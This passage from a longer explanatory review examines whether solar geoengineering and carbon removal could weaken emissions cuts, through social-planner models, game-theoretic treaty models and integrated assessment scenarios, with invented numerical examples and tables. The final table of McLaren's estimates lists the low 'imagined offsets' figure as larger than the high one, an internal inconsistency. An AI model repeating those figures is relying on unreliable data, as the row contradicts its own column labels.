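Random assignment would control for the shared background better. In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues sent local politicians in six Western countries invitations to a real webinar on climate solutions and varied the wording, for example by including data on local opinion in some. The experiment concerned ordinary climate policy, but a parliament's research service could adapt the method by offering briefings on solar geoengineering to randomly chosen legislators and comparing their later votes on climate bills with those of the other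 legislators. An effect would be easy to miss, because legislators talk to one another and party leaders often decide their votes. The trial would also need enough legislators who were undecided about emissions cuts, since the American and Russian cases suggest that opponents of cuts would oppose them with or without geoengineering.

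## Economic models with a single decision-maker

Governments have so little history of responding to solar geoengineering that economists have mostly studied the question with models. In the simplest models, a single decision-maker, called a social planner, chooses emissions cuts and cooling for the whole world to minimize the total loss. Unlike any real government, the planner has no voters, lobbies or rivals and never miscalculates. The planner's choices still help show when smaller emissions cuts might be justified, a possibility Morrow suggested.

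### Why an ideal planner would cut less

Suppose, using invented numbers, that warming would reach 10 units without any policy. Emissions cuts that reduce warming by A units cost ½A², so each further cut costs more than the one before. Solar geoengineering that cools by G units costs ¼G², half as much as the same amount of cuts. The remaining warming does damage of ½(10 − A − G)².

Without cooling, the planner should keep cutting emissions until the next small cut costs as much as the damage it prevents. With these formulas, the next cut costs A per unit and prevents damage of 10 − A per unit, so the best choice is A = 5. The cuts cost 12.5 and the remaining warming does 12.5 of damage, for a total loss of 25.

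When cooling is available, the planner can reduce the damage in two ways and should use each until the next unit costs as much as the damage it prevents. The next unit of emissions cuts costs A and the next unit of cooling costs ½G, so both must equal the warming that remains. That gives A = 2.5 and G = 5, with 2.5 units of warming left and a total loss of 12.5. Emissions cuts and the total loss are both half what they are without cooling.

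This version overstates the benefits of cooling because it omits the harm from carbon dioxide that reflecting sunlight cannot prevent, such as ocean acidification. Suppose that this harm is ½(10 − A)², which only emissions cuts can reduce. The planner then cuts emissions more, with or without cooling, and cooling makes less difference.

| Version of the example | Emissions cuts | Cooling | Warming left | Total loss |
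|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is the only harm, no cooling | 5 | – | 5 | 25 |
| Warming is the only harm, with cooling | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Carbon harm added, no cooling | 6.67 | – | 3.33 | 33.3 |
| Carbon harm added, with cooling | 5.71 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 28.6 |

With the carbon harm included, the availability of cooling reduces emissions cuts by 14% instead of 50%. Society still gains, though by 4.8 instead of 12.5.

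*An Economic Anatomy of Optimal Climate Policy* (Moreno-Cruz, Wagner and Keith, 2018) analyses a fuller version in which carbon dioxide builds up over time and cooling has harmful side effects. The planner offsets a constant share m of the warming, so the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide is proportional to (1 − m)κλ² + σ, where κ measures the damage from warming, λ is the warming that each tonne causes, and σ is the harm that carbon dioxide does directly. Cooling reduces only the first term, which represents the harm from warming.

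If the planner has no way to remove carbon dioxide, emissions still fall to zero in the long run, but more of the gas accumulates first. For example, if κλ² and σ are equal and the planner offsets half the warming, the harm per tonne falls by a quarter, the final stock of carbon dioxide is a third higher, and the final warming is a third lower. Moreno-Cruz and colleagues conclude that solar geoengineering leads to higher emissions, lower temperatures and higher welfare, though their model leaves out behavioural reactions.

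Clark's critic could still object that later generations inherit the larger stock of carbon dioxide. But the smaller cuts are not a mistake by the planner's own criteria, so anyone who thinks they would harm society overall has to identify some further failure.

One possible failure is that the government ignores part of the harm. Suppose the government in the example disregards the carbon harm altogether. Without cooling, it would choose cuts of 5, and the true loss would be 37.5. With cooling, it would choose cuts of 2.5, and the true loss would be 40.6. Cooling would now leave society worse off, even though it works exactly as promised and costs no more than before. McLaren expected this harm to occur when decision-makers overrate a substitute for emissions cuts.

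### A government that cannot commit to a carbon tax

A breakthrough could also do harm when the government overlooks nothing. Acemoglu and Rafey (2018), in *Mirage on the Horizon*, model a government that wants the best for society and knows all the relevant facts, but cannot bind itself or its successors to a future carbon tax. Governments do go back on climate policies: Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, and Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014. Events in the model happen in this order:

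1. Energy firms decide whether to pay a fixed cost for cleaner technology, such as wind or solar power.
2. New companies replace some of these firms and inherit any clean technology they have installed.
3. The government sets the carbon tax.
4. Firms decide how much to produce.

Firms choose their technology before the government sets the tax, so a high tax can no longer persuade them to invest. The government's best option is then to set the tax equal to the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Firms foresee this and plan for a tax at that level, whatever the government has promised.

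Let Γ be the cost of the clean technology, λ the chance that a new company replaces the firm, and Ψ(τ) the extra profit from the technology when the carbon tax is τ. A firm invests only if (1 − λ)Ψ(τ) is at least Γ. It ignores the benefit to the company that might replace it, so firms together invest less than would be best for society. A credible promise of a higher tax would correct this, but none is available.

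If firms learn that solar geoengineering will soon reduce the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide, they expect a lower carbon tax, and some decide not to invest in clean technology. Emissions rise, and because each extra tonne does more harm as carbon dioxide accumulates, the expected tax rises again. This continues until the tax is back at its original level, where investing just breaks even. Carbon prices alone would therefore not reveal the mitigation deterrence, even though less clean technology is in use and more carbon dioxide is in the air.

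Total damage can also rise. If damage grows with the square of the carbon dioxide stock, a technology that reduces the damage from any given stock by 10% lets the stock grow by about 11% before the tax returns to its earlier level. Total damage is then about 11% higher than before the breakthrough.

Higher damage does not always leave society worse off, because firms save the cost of the clean technology they decide not to install. With the same damage curve, the outcome depends on λ, the chance that a firm is replaced, and on the share of the extra profit from clean technology that comes from paying less carbon tax. Society loses if λ is more than half that share. For example, if tax savings provide 60% of the extra profit, society loses when λ is above 30%. If firms faced no risk of replacement, they would already be investing the right amount, and the breakthrough would make society better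 off.

The result also disappears if the government can subsidise clean technology without any waste, because it then no longer needs a high carbon tax to encourage investment. The result applies only to modest advances, since a breakthrough large enough to end investment in clean technology altogether could still reduce total damage. It also requires that some firms' decisions to invest depend on the expected tax. MacCracken's argument about cheap wind and solar power is relevant here, because a firm that would profit from clean power without any carbon tax would invest even if it expected the tax to fall. The model fits much better in industries where clean technology is still expensive.

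The argument also applies to other responses to climate change. Acemoglu and Rafey find that carbon removal discourages investment in clean technology too, and they put adaptation in the same category as solar geoengineering. They note that if China reduced its emissions, each tonne of American emissions would do less harm, and American firms would have less reason to invest. Few people would object to Chinese emissions cuts on those grounds. A more natural response is to look for ways to make carbon taxes harder to repeal.

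Still, the model identifies a mechanism that the surveys could not. Research could discourage investment by leading firms to expect lower carbon taxes, even if no voter or minister changes their mind. This could happen years before anyone deploys the technology. The mechanism is plausible but theoretical, and Acemoglu and Rafey did not test whether energy companies have ever changed an investment because they expected geoengineering.

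They also relax two of their more generous assumptions. If the government gives environmental damage less weight than it deserves, a breakthrough is more likely to leave society worse off. If the breakthrough is uncertain, the worst outcome occurs when firms confidently expect it and it doesn't happen, because by then they have passed up the clean technology that society turns out to need.

### Planning for a technology that may not work

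A careful planner would allow for that possibility from the start. In the version of the example where warming is the only harm, suppose the planner must choose emissions cuts before learning whether cooling works. If it works, the planner will use it to remove two-thirds of the warming that remains after the cuts. The combined cost of the cooling and the remaining damage is then (10 − A)²/6, compared with (10 − A)²/2 if cooling fails. If the chance of success is p, the best choice is A = 10(3 − 2p)/(6 − 2p).

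| Chance that cooling works | Best emissions cuts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 2.5 |

Emissions cuts fall slowly at first, then faster, as cooling becomes more likely to succeed. At even odds, the planner gives up 1 unit of cuts, less than half of the 2.5 units it would give up if success were certain. Cutting less increases the loss if cooling fails, from 26 after cuts of 4 to 31.25 after cuts of 2.5.

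Overconfidence can therefore turn a useful option into a harmful one. Suppose the government treats success as certain and cuts only 2.5. The expected loss is then 31.25 − 18.75p, where p is the true chance of success. If p is below one-third, this loss exceeds the 25 that society would have lost without the option.

The economists Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni found a similar pattern in a much more detailed model of the world's economy and energy system. In their main case, solar geoengineering had a 50% chance of becoming available in 2050. They assumed it would then be cheap and free of side effects, which made it as attractive a substitute for emissions cuts as possible. Emissions before 2050 were still only slightly higher than in a plan without that possibility. With an 80% chance of success, the best plan still included about 60% of the cuts the planner would otherwise have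 made. According to a VoxEU column, they concluded that, from an economic point of view, the possibility of geoengineering does not justify significantly delaying emissions cuts.

The effect on the carbon price was larger. At even odds, the best starting price fell by about a third, from about $29 a tonne to $19. The price can fall this far while emissions barely change because the last cuts in an ambitious plan are the most expensive, so giving up a few of them saves a lot of money. A government that adopted the lower price would still be following the planner's advice, but its critics would see a carbon tax cut by a third and could reasonably ask whether the remaining price would survive the next election.

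The result also depends on how the chance that cooling works is related to the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. If cooling is most likely to work when the climate proves most sensitive, it is better insurance, and the planner can cut emissions less beforehand. If it is most likely to fail in those cases, the planner should cut more. Emmerling and Tavoni noted that scientists know little about which is closer to the truth, and research could help to answer this question.

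### How expected deployment affects prices today

In Emmerling and Tavoni's model, the planner decides how much cooling to use. Hartzmark and Shue instead assume that the planner sets a global carbon tax but does not control geoengineering. In their model, once warming reaches 2 °C, at about 512 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, a country suffering badly from heat starts a geoengineering programme or pushes others to start one, which prevents all further warming. The planner sets the carbon tax equal to the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

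The model also includes inventors, who may discover a very cheap source of clean energy, such as fusion, or a cheap way to remove 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. They are likely to succeed sooner if the market offers them higher profits. Hartzmark and Shue compare three versions of this world, which they call regimes:

- In the first, nobody ever uses geoengineering.
- In the second, geoengineering starts at 2 °C and never fails.
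- In the third, it has a 0.5% chance each year of stopping for good. If it stops, the world suffers a termination shock that also does lasting damage to the economy, reducing productivity by 1% at 600 ppm and 12.5% at 800 ppm.

The second regime isolates the effect the objection predicts. At 600 ppm, the social cost of carbon is $121 a tonne without geoengineering and $33 with a programme that can never fail. The planner therefore taxes emissions much less, and fossil fuels stay in use longer.

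The risk of termination partly reverses this, because each extra tonne emitted would worsen the shock. In the third regime, the social cost of carbon falls as deployment approaches and then rises, and above about 665 ppm it is higher than it would be without geoengineering. Fossil-fuel companies gain from the lower tax at first, but above about 667 ppm they are worth less than they would be without geoengineering.

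The social cost of carbon and the value of a company both depend on what people expect to happen later, so the prospect of geoengineering affects them today. At the current carbon dioxide level of 427 ppm, the prospect of geoengineering with termination risk lowers the social cost of carbon by about 3.4%, from $70 a tonne to $68, and raises the value of fossil-fuel companies by 6.5%. The effects are small because deployment is still decades away and a breakthrough may come first. If carbon dioxide reaches 512 ppm without a breakthrough, the social cost of carbon is 45% lower than it would otherwise be, and fossil-fuel companies are worth 59% more.

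The timing of deployment matters a great deal. When Hartzmark and Shue assumed a programme that held warming at 1.5 °C instead of 2 °C, today's carbon tax fell by about 29% and the value of fossil-fuel companies rose by about 30%. The 3.4% reduction in the carbon tax is therefore not an upper limit, and news that made early deployment seem likely could have a much larger effect. They suggest that anticipation of geoengineering may help explain why actual carbon taxes are so low, but a 3.4% reduction would explain very little.

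The incentive to improve carbon removal stays weaker for longer. In the model, governments pay the social cost of carbon for each tonne removed, so a lower social cost also reduces the reward for inventing a better method. The reward stays below its level without geoengineering until carbon dioxide reaches 706 ppm, which would take more than 90 years at 3 ppm a year, roughly the model's emissions without a carbon tax. Above 706 ppm, the reward is higher than it would be without geoengineering, because carbon removal is the only way to reduce the warming that the programme is masking.

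This long period of weaker rewards delays the invention surprisingly little. The average wait is 49 years without geoengineering and 50 years with it. Hartzmark and Shue chose the model's settings to produce a 50-year wait, so only the one-year difference is a finding. That difference depends on how strongly inventors respond to carbon prices, which Hartzmark and Shue list among the things economists understand poorly.

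### Whether the world gains, and what would reverse the result

Under the baseline assumptions, the world is better off with geoengineering, even with the termination risk and the weaker incentives. The gain is worth 0.015% of consumption today, or roughly $15 billion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. If the world reaches 512 ppm without either breakthrough, the gain from that point on is 0.19% of consumption. Most of the gain comes from avoided warming while the world waits for new technology. Hartzmark and Shue conclude that a ban on geoengineering would not necessarily make the world better off.

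Two changes reverse the result together, but neither does so alone. One shortens the programme's average length from 200 years to 25. The other makes a termination shock do more damage than before when the programme has masked only a little warming. Hartzmark and Shue kept the loss at 800 ppm at 12.5% but changed the shape of the curve, which by their formula raises the loss at 600 ppm from 1% to about 2.8%. With both changes, geoengineering leaves the world worse off by 0.006% of consumption today and by 0.073% at 512 ppm.

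A programme might well have to run for much longer than 25 years. *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (Hornigold and Allen, 2021) gives a simple formula for how long temporary cooling must last when emissions fall steadily through zero and carbon removal then expands at the same pace. The programme lasts 4T/R years, where T is the amount by which it lowers peak warming and R is the rate of warming at the start. Lowering a peak of 2 °C to 1.5 °C, with warming of 0.25 °C per decade, would take 80 years. The paper's fuller calculations suggest that the programme would last at least a century, alongside large-scale carbon removal, unless the climate is unusually sensitive.

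At the baseline risk of 0.5% a year, a programme that had to run for a century would have about a 39% chance of stopping early. At 4% a year, which corresponds to an average life of 25 years, the chance would be about 98%. For their own programme, Hartzmark and Shue find only a 64% chance of winding it down before it fails at 650 ppm, even with cheap clean energy and cheap carbon removal already available.

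The baseline result also turns negative at very high levels of carbon dioxide. If neither breakthrough has arrived by 831 ppm, the world's expected future is worse with a running programme than without one at the same level. The gain measured today can still be positive because this outcome is unlikely in the model and far in the future.

Side effects may matter more than either of these conditions. The model leaves out any harm the programme does while operating, such as altering rainfall or damaging the ozone layer, and Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that including it would make geoengineering less attractive in every case. Since the gain at 512 ppm is 0.19% of consumption, ongoing harms equal to a few tenths of a percent would probably cancel it. The omission also helps explain why, of the deployment rules they tested, starting immediately and preventing all further warming raised welfare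 most.

Some of their other assumptions are pessimistic. They rule out restarting a programme that has stopped, and they do not let governments offer prizes for new technology. The first is probably more important, because a government facing a termination shock would have a strong reason to resume flights.

The most important assumption for the objection is about the carbon tax. In the baseline, every country taxes carbon at its full social cost, which Hartzmark and Shue call optimistic. They also ran versions in which governments charge only 75% or 50% of that cost. The benefit of geoengineering was larger in these versions, reaching 0.038% of consumption at 50%, because lower carbon taxes leave more warming to avoid. But they applied the same percentage with and without geoengineering. Opponents of research fear that governments would lower the tax once they expected to be able to cool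 the planet, for example from half of the social cost to a quarter. None of the variations includes that response.

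## Game-theoretic models of rival countries

A single planner counts the worldwide benefits of an emissions cut, but a real government pays the full cost of its own cuts and receives only a small share of the benefit. It therefore gains by leaving the work to others, which economists call free-riding. No world authority can impose a carbon tax or keep a country in a treaty. *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering* (Finus and Furini, 2022) reproduces the standard result that when identical countries can freely join or leave a climate treaty, only three stay in it, however many countries there are.

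Solar geoengineering may lead to too much cooling, whereas free-riding leads countries to cut emissions too little. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this a "free-driver" problem, because cooling is so cheap that one state that believed itself in danger could carry it out alone. Suppose three countries want 0.5, 1 and 1.5 °C of cooling. The third can impose 1.5 °C on everyone, and the others have no easy way to remove the excess. Weitzman proposed that countries set the amount by supermajority vote. Finus and Furini object that he did not explain how countries would agree to such a rule, or what they could do about those that refused it.

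Fear of a free driver might lead other countries to cut emissions further, so that no country wants to deploy. Or they might cut emissions less, because they expect another country to provide the cooling.

### An illustration with two countries

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more unit of emissions cuts would cost country A 3 and bring countries A and B benefits worth 2 each. The two countries together would have a net gain of 1, but A counts only its own benefit, so it does not make the cut.

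Now suppose that B will deploy solar geoengineering unless A makes this cut, and that deployment would reduce A's payoff by L. The cut is then worth 2 + L to A, and A makes it if that value exceeds 3. A therefore cuts if L is 5, which makes the cut worth 7, but not if L is 0.5, which makes it worth only 2.5. If deployment would benefit A, L is negative, and A has even less reason to cut than it had before B acquired the technology.

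In practice, A could rarely be sure that its cut would prevent deployment. If the cut lowers the chance of deployment by p, A cuts only when 2 + pL exceeds 3. With L at 5, the cut would have to lower that chance by more than 20 percentage points.

The illustration also leaves out B's own emissions. If B can cool itself cheaply, it has less reason to cut them, so total cuts rise only if A increases its cuts by more than B reduces its own.

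### Similar and dissimilar countries

*Mitigation and the Geoengineering Threat* (Moreno-Cruz, 2015) models two countries that choose their emissions cuts in one period and their solar geoengineering in the next, so each can foresee how its cuts will affect the other's later decision. When the countries are similar, the prospect of solar geoengineering makes them free-ride more. When they are different enough, the country threatened by the other's geoengineering may cut emissions even more than the two would have chosen together.

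*Mitigation strategies under the threat of solar radiation management* (Prieur, Quaas and Schumacher, 2019) describes two opposing effects that help explain these results. The "cooling effect" encourages A to emit more, because B will respond to extra emissions with extra cooling. If B offsets 60% of any extra warming, A experiences only 40% of it. The "hazard effect" encourages A to emit less, because deployment may disrupt A's climate and make any remaining warming more harmful. By the paper's formula, the hazard effect outweighs the cooling effect in this case only if each further bit of warming does A at least 2.5 times as much harm with deployment as without it. Similar countries want similar amounts of cooling, so each has less reason to fear the other's deployment.

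Country A can cut emissions too much because it counts the loss it avoids but ignores whatever B would have gained from deploying solar geoengineering. Moreno-Cruz concluded that the two countries would do better to negotiate a treaty under which both cut emissions.

### Cutting emissions to stay below a threshold

Prieur and colleagues asked whether countries would make such a bargain. Their model has two regions, one more vulnerable to warming than the other, and the game runs in this order:

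1. The regions decide whether to commit to keeping their total emissions below the level at which the vulnerable region would deploy.
2. Each region chooses its emissions.
3. In a later period, each region chooses how much solar geoengineering to use.

In one model with two regions, the vulnerable region can use solar geoengineering to control its own climate, but this makes damage in the other region uncertain and, on average, larger. The other region may therefore prefer to keep emissions below the threshold that would trigger deployment, even if it has to make all the extra cuts itself. This result requires the expected harm from deployment to be large and the extra cuts to be small.

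In the version of the model fitted to real data, the vulnerable region consists of sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and the other region is the rest of the world. Deployment raises the rest of the world's expected damage by about 7% at any given temperature. Both regions are better off below the threshold, but the threshold is 8.568 billion tonnes of carbon a year and actual emissions in 2010 were 8.617 billion, so the threat cuts emissions by only about 0.6%. The gains are about $7 billion for the rest of the world and $1 billion for the vulnerable region, or roughly 0.01% of each region's income.

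The required cut is small largely because cooling is assumed to cost about $167 billion per degree. The threshold in the model is proportional to this price, so at half the price the regions would have to halve their emissions to prevent deployment, and many estimates are far lower still. The threatened region might then prefer to accept deployment. The calibration shows that a threat could be worth heeding when a tiny cut would remove it, but this is weak evidence that a threat could produce deep cuts.

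Prieur and colleagues also treat each region as a single decision-maker. This assumes that the United States, China, India and Europe have already solved the free-rider problem among themselves.

### When fear of the technology raises ambition

*Geoengineering in climate negotiations* (Fabre and Wagner, 2020) presents the simplest of these models, which requires only the order in which two countries rank three outcomes: high emissions cuts, low cuts and geoengineering. The countries first choose high or low cuts, then decide whether to deploy geoengineering. The less ambitious country sets the overall level of cuts, so high cuts require both countries, but either can impose geoengineering alone.

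| Country A's ranking, best to worst | Country B's ranking, best to worst | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low cuts, high cuts, geoengineering | High cuts, low cuts, geoengineering | Low cuts |
| Low cuts, high cuts, geoengineering | High cuts, geoengineering, low cuts | High cuts |
| Low cuts, geoengineering, high cuts | High cuts, geoengineering, low cuts | Geoengineering |
| Any order | Geoengineering first | Geoengineering |

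The threat raises cuts only in the second row, where B would deploy if cuts stayed low and A dislikes deployment more than the cost of high cuts. In the first row, B prefers low cuts to deploying, so the threat is not credible. In the third row, A would rather accept geoengineering than pay for high cuts.

Fabre and Wagner use this to make an unusual argument against research, which is that it could remove the pressure for high cuts. Suppose the countries start in the second row, where uncertainty about the technology frightens A into action. If research showed that the technology was safe, A would stop fearing it, and the outcome would be geoengineering. If research showed that it was catastrophic, B would no longer be willing to deploy it, and the outcome would be low cuts. But relying on ignorance to keep the pressure on is dangerous, because if A misjudged B's resolve, B would deploy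 a technology that nobody understood.

The argument also depends on two strong assumptions. Fabre and Wagner assume that no country would want geoengineering if both made high cuts, which rules out combining high cuts with a moderate amount of geoengineering. They also assume that the less ambitious country determines the overall level of cuts. Finus and Furini question this second assumption, because economists usually add up each country's contribution. The climate responds to total emissions, so a large country's cuts help even if another country does little.

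### A treaty held together by a threat

The boldest claim for the threat comes from Millard-Ball (2011), in *The Tuvalu Syndrome*, who argued that it could bring every country into a climate treaty. The title refers to the low-lying island state of Tuvalu, which might see solar geoengineering as its only chance of survival. The formal model, however, has any number of identical countries, which move in four stages:

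1. Each country decides whether to join the treaty.
2. The members choose their emissions cuts together.
3. Each outsider chooses its own cuts.
4. All countries decide whether to deploy. If they want to, one of them, chosen at random, succeeds.

In some models, solar geoengineering benefits the country that deploys it and harms all the others. The benefit shrinks as the world cuts emissions, so beyond some level of total cuts no country wants to deploy. If the harm to others is large enough, a treaty that includes every country and requires just enough cuts to reach this level can hold, because any country that left would trigger deployment. If the harm is too small, deployment goes ahead and countries cut emissions less than they would have without the technology.

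Millard-Ball presented the treaty as a possibility, no more certain than the fear that solar geoengineering would undermine emissions cuts. Even if the treaty forms, its members cut emissions only enough to prevent deployment, which is probably less than would be best for the world. Deployment can also remain a stable outcome if the shortfall in emissions cuts is too large for any one country to make up. He described Tuvalu and other cases of unequal countries in words, but did not solve the model for them.

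Finus and Furini found a mistake in his analysis. He had assumed that if one country left, the others would keep making the cuts agreed under the full treaty. In their version, the remaining members reconsider their cuts, which adds a second condition, that the harm from deployment must not be too large.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Ten identical countries can prevent deployment by cutting emissions by a total of 90 units. Cutting q units costs a country ½q², and the only benefit is avoiding deployment, which would cause each country a loss of L.

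| Countries sharing the cuts | Units cut by each | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 18 | 162 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 253 |

A treaty of all ten countries holds only when L, the loss each country would suffer from deployment, is at least 40.5 and less than 50. If L is 45, each of the ten will pay 40.5 to avoid deployment. If one left, the other nine would have to pay 50 each, which is more than they would lose from deployment, so they would give up and deployment would follow. No country therefore gains by leaving. If L is 60, the nine would rather pay 50 each than suffer deployment, so the tenth can leave, pay nothing and still avoid deployment. If L is 200, the treaty shrinks to five members.

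Finus and Furini also find in their full model that larger treaties need smaller side effects. Yet the total cuts in the example are 90 units whether ten countries make them or five. Very harmful side effects therefore reduce participation but need not reduce total cuts, as long as the remaining members can make them. In reality, a handful of countries might be unable to cut enough, however much they feared deployment.

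Millard-Ball, unlike Fabre and Wagner, thought his result supported research. He wanted scientists to study what a "selfish geoengineer" would do, a country that chose the method best for itself and ignored the harm to others. Most modelling had assumed a benevolent operator trying to restore the global temperature. A selfish operator would probably frighten other countries more, giving them more reason to cut emissions.

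### Who could make a credible threat

A threat works only if other countries believe it. Millard-Ball imagined Tuvalu getting the technology from a rich philanthropist, or buying enough artillery guns to fire particles into the stratosphere. He recognised another country might destroy the equipment, but thought public sympathy for a nation threatened by rising seas would make an attack less likely.

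Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China could carry out stratospheric aerosol injection at scale if other nations objected. Martin and Moore are more worried about unilateral action. They argue that many states and even some private actors could afford the injections, and that international law would only weakly restrain them. These views are compatible, since many countries might be able to start a programme that only a few could protect for decades.

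The countries most able to carry out the threat, which are the world's two largest emitters, are therefore not the desperate ones. If China threatened to deploy solar geoengineering, emissions cuts by smaller countries would do little to satisfy it, while China could reduce the danger by cutting its own emissions.

Other countries might also respond by cancelling the cooling, which is known as counter-geoengineering. Heyen et al. (2019) found that this can stop a free driver from imposing its preferred temperature, and that it leads either to cooperation or to an escalating contest, depending on how far the countries' preferred temperatures differ.

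Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, gives a numerical example of such a contest. One group of countries wants the world 2 degrees cooler and another wants it 1 degree warmer. The first applies 1.67 units of cooling and the second 1.33 units of warming, so 3 units of effort lower the temperature by only a third of a degree. They could reach the same temperature with a ninth of the effort by cooperating.

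Lehmann's model does not include emissions cuts, and counter-geoengineering could affect them in either direction. If A can cheaply cancel B's cooling, B's threat gives A little reason to cut emissions, but if A expects a costly struggle over the temperature, A has more reason to cut emissions to avoid it.

### Would governments respond to it?

The side effects would have to fall on countries that have large emissions to cut. Millard-Ball gives reasons why the harm might be uneven. For example, ozone loss would particularly affect high southern latitudes, and cooling would not help fisheries damaged by ocean acidification. He also admits that scientists knew almost nothing about how large these harms would be. The group games described earlier support the models' finding that people do more to avoid a more dangerous technology, but they cannot measure how dangerous the real one would be.

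All of these models also assume that countries know exactly how much they must cut emissions to prevent deployment. In Millard-Ball's treaty, the smallest shortfall triggers deployment. If the threshold is uncertain, one country's extra cuts only slightly reduce the chance of deployment, so each threatened country has a reason to leave the cuts to the others, and the free-rider problem returns.

Governments must also care enough about the distant future. Finus and Furini tested this with a repeated game, in which a country that breaks the treaty gains for one period before the others respond. Where the threat of deployment has no effect, a treaty of all countries holds if they value each period at least half as much as the one before. Within the range of side effects where the threat is credible, large side effects lower this requirement, but those near the bottom of the range raise it. The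 one-half threshold is harder to meet when periods are longer. If others take 5 years to respond, it lets countries discount the future by up to about 15% a year, which is an easy condition to satisfy. If the response takes 20 years, the limit is about 3.5% a year, and many governments may be less patient than that.

Delay also matters in the two-country illustration. Suppose the loss of 5 would occur in 30 years and A discounts the future by 5% a year, the rate Prieur and colleagues use. The loss then has a present value of about 1.16, so the cut is worth 3.16 and A still makes it, though narrowly. If the cut lowered the chance of deployment by only 50 percentage points, it would be worth 2.58, and A would not make it.

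## How promised technologies enter climate targets and plans

Discounting can also delay emissions cuts through the computer models that governments use to plan them. When modellers add a promised technology to their scenarios, a temperature target looks reachable with slower cuts, and governments and companies plan for those slower cuts. If the technology then falls short, the extra carbon dioxide is already in the air. This can happen even if there is no rival country and nobody becomes less willing to cut emissions.

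The best-studied example is carbon removal. Its main forms are planting forests, filtering carbon dioxide out of the air with machines (direct air capture), and burning plants for energy while capturing and burying the carbon dioxide (bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS).

### Why models postpone emissions cuts

Integrated assessment models represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together. A modeller sets a temperature limit or a carbon budget (the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit), and the software finds the cheapest way to stay within it. Suppose, with invented figures, that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $60 and removing a tonne in 45 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later cost counts as about $22 today, so the cheapest plan is to emit the tonne now and remove it later.

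In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters by running one global model with and without carbon removal. The runs limited warming to about 1.75 °C and used a 5% discount rate.

| Result | With carbon removal | Without carbon removal |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 | 28.6 billion tonnes | 12.1 billion tonnes |
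| Annual fall in emissions in the 2020s | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| Fossil fuels' share of final energy use in 2030 | 65% | 37% |

With a discount rate of 1%, the gap in 2030 emissions narrows from 16.5 billion tonnes to 9.4 billion. Few governments would have cut emissions by 11% a year without carbon removal, so neither gap is an estimate of the emissions that removal has caused. The plan without removal costs about 3% of world income over the century, compared with 1% for the plan with it.

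The model normally treats future carbon removal as certain to work. When Grant and colleagues instead assumed a 20% chance that removal would fail, the best plan cut 2030 emissions by a further 3 to 17 billion tonnes.

*Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) describes a study of how the EU could cut its emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. When the plan included bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), emissions from buildings fell by 36% instead of 87%, and emissions from industry by 65% instead of 78%. Almost 90% of the carbon dioxide removal from BECCS replaced emissions cuts elsewhere. If BECCS then failed, the EU would have to renovate its buildings decades late.

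### A succession of promises

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson argue that carbon removal is the latest in a series of technological promises. They divide the history of climate policy since 1990 into five phases.

| Phase | Form of the target | Main technological promises |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
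| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power plants |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture at power plants, early BECCS |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A carbon budget | BECCS |
| Paris, 2015 | A maximum temperature | BECCS, direct air capture and other forms of removal |

In their account, each technology enters the models as a cheaper way to meet a target and becomes indispensable as delay uses up the alternatives. The delay need not have been intentional. Once emissions had risen far enough, modellers had almost no way to produce a scenario that met the target without adding later carbon removal. Markusson and colleagues argue that these scenarios helped governments conclude in Paris that they could meet their goals without abrupt changes to the economy.

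Carbon capture at power plants is the most concrete case. According to Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020), for years regulators approved new coal plants on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready". McLaren and Markusson say this promise made it easier to build fossil-fuel plants, while carbon capture hardly got beyond research facilities.

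Governments' reluctance to pay for faster emissions cuts could explain the history of promised technologies equally well. Governments may have used whatever technology was available as an excuse, and without one they might have abandoned their targets instead of cutting faster. The examples come mainly from Britain, and the list of technologies that disappointed omits wind and solar power, which were also promised when they were still expensive.

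Markusson and colleagues place much of the blame on a political system that favours markets and technical solutions. Keith had complained that the writer Naomi Klein, who makes a similar argument, was trying to solve capitalism's problems instead of the climate's. Markusson and colleagues reply that powerful interests had already narrowed the goals of climate policy. But if the political system keeps producing promises, as they believe, blocking research on one technology may only lead to promises about another.

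### How much warming could carbon removal add?

McLaren estimated the effect of deterrence by carbon removal up to 2100 in what he calls a plausible worst case. He added together three kinds of loss:

- Substitution and failure: governments replace planned cuts with removal that never happens.
- Rebounds: removal projects cause new emissions, for example when oil companies pump captured carbon dioxide underground to force out more oil.
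- Imagined offsets: several people or companies postpone cuts because of the same removal. If volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes of carbon, the volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a buyer of carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes.

| Additional carbon in the air by 2100, in billions of tonnes | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 156 | 229 |
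| Rebounds | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total | 371 | 444 | 545 |

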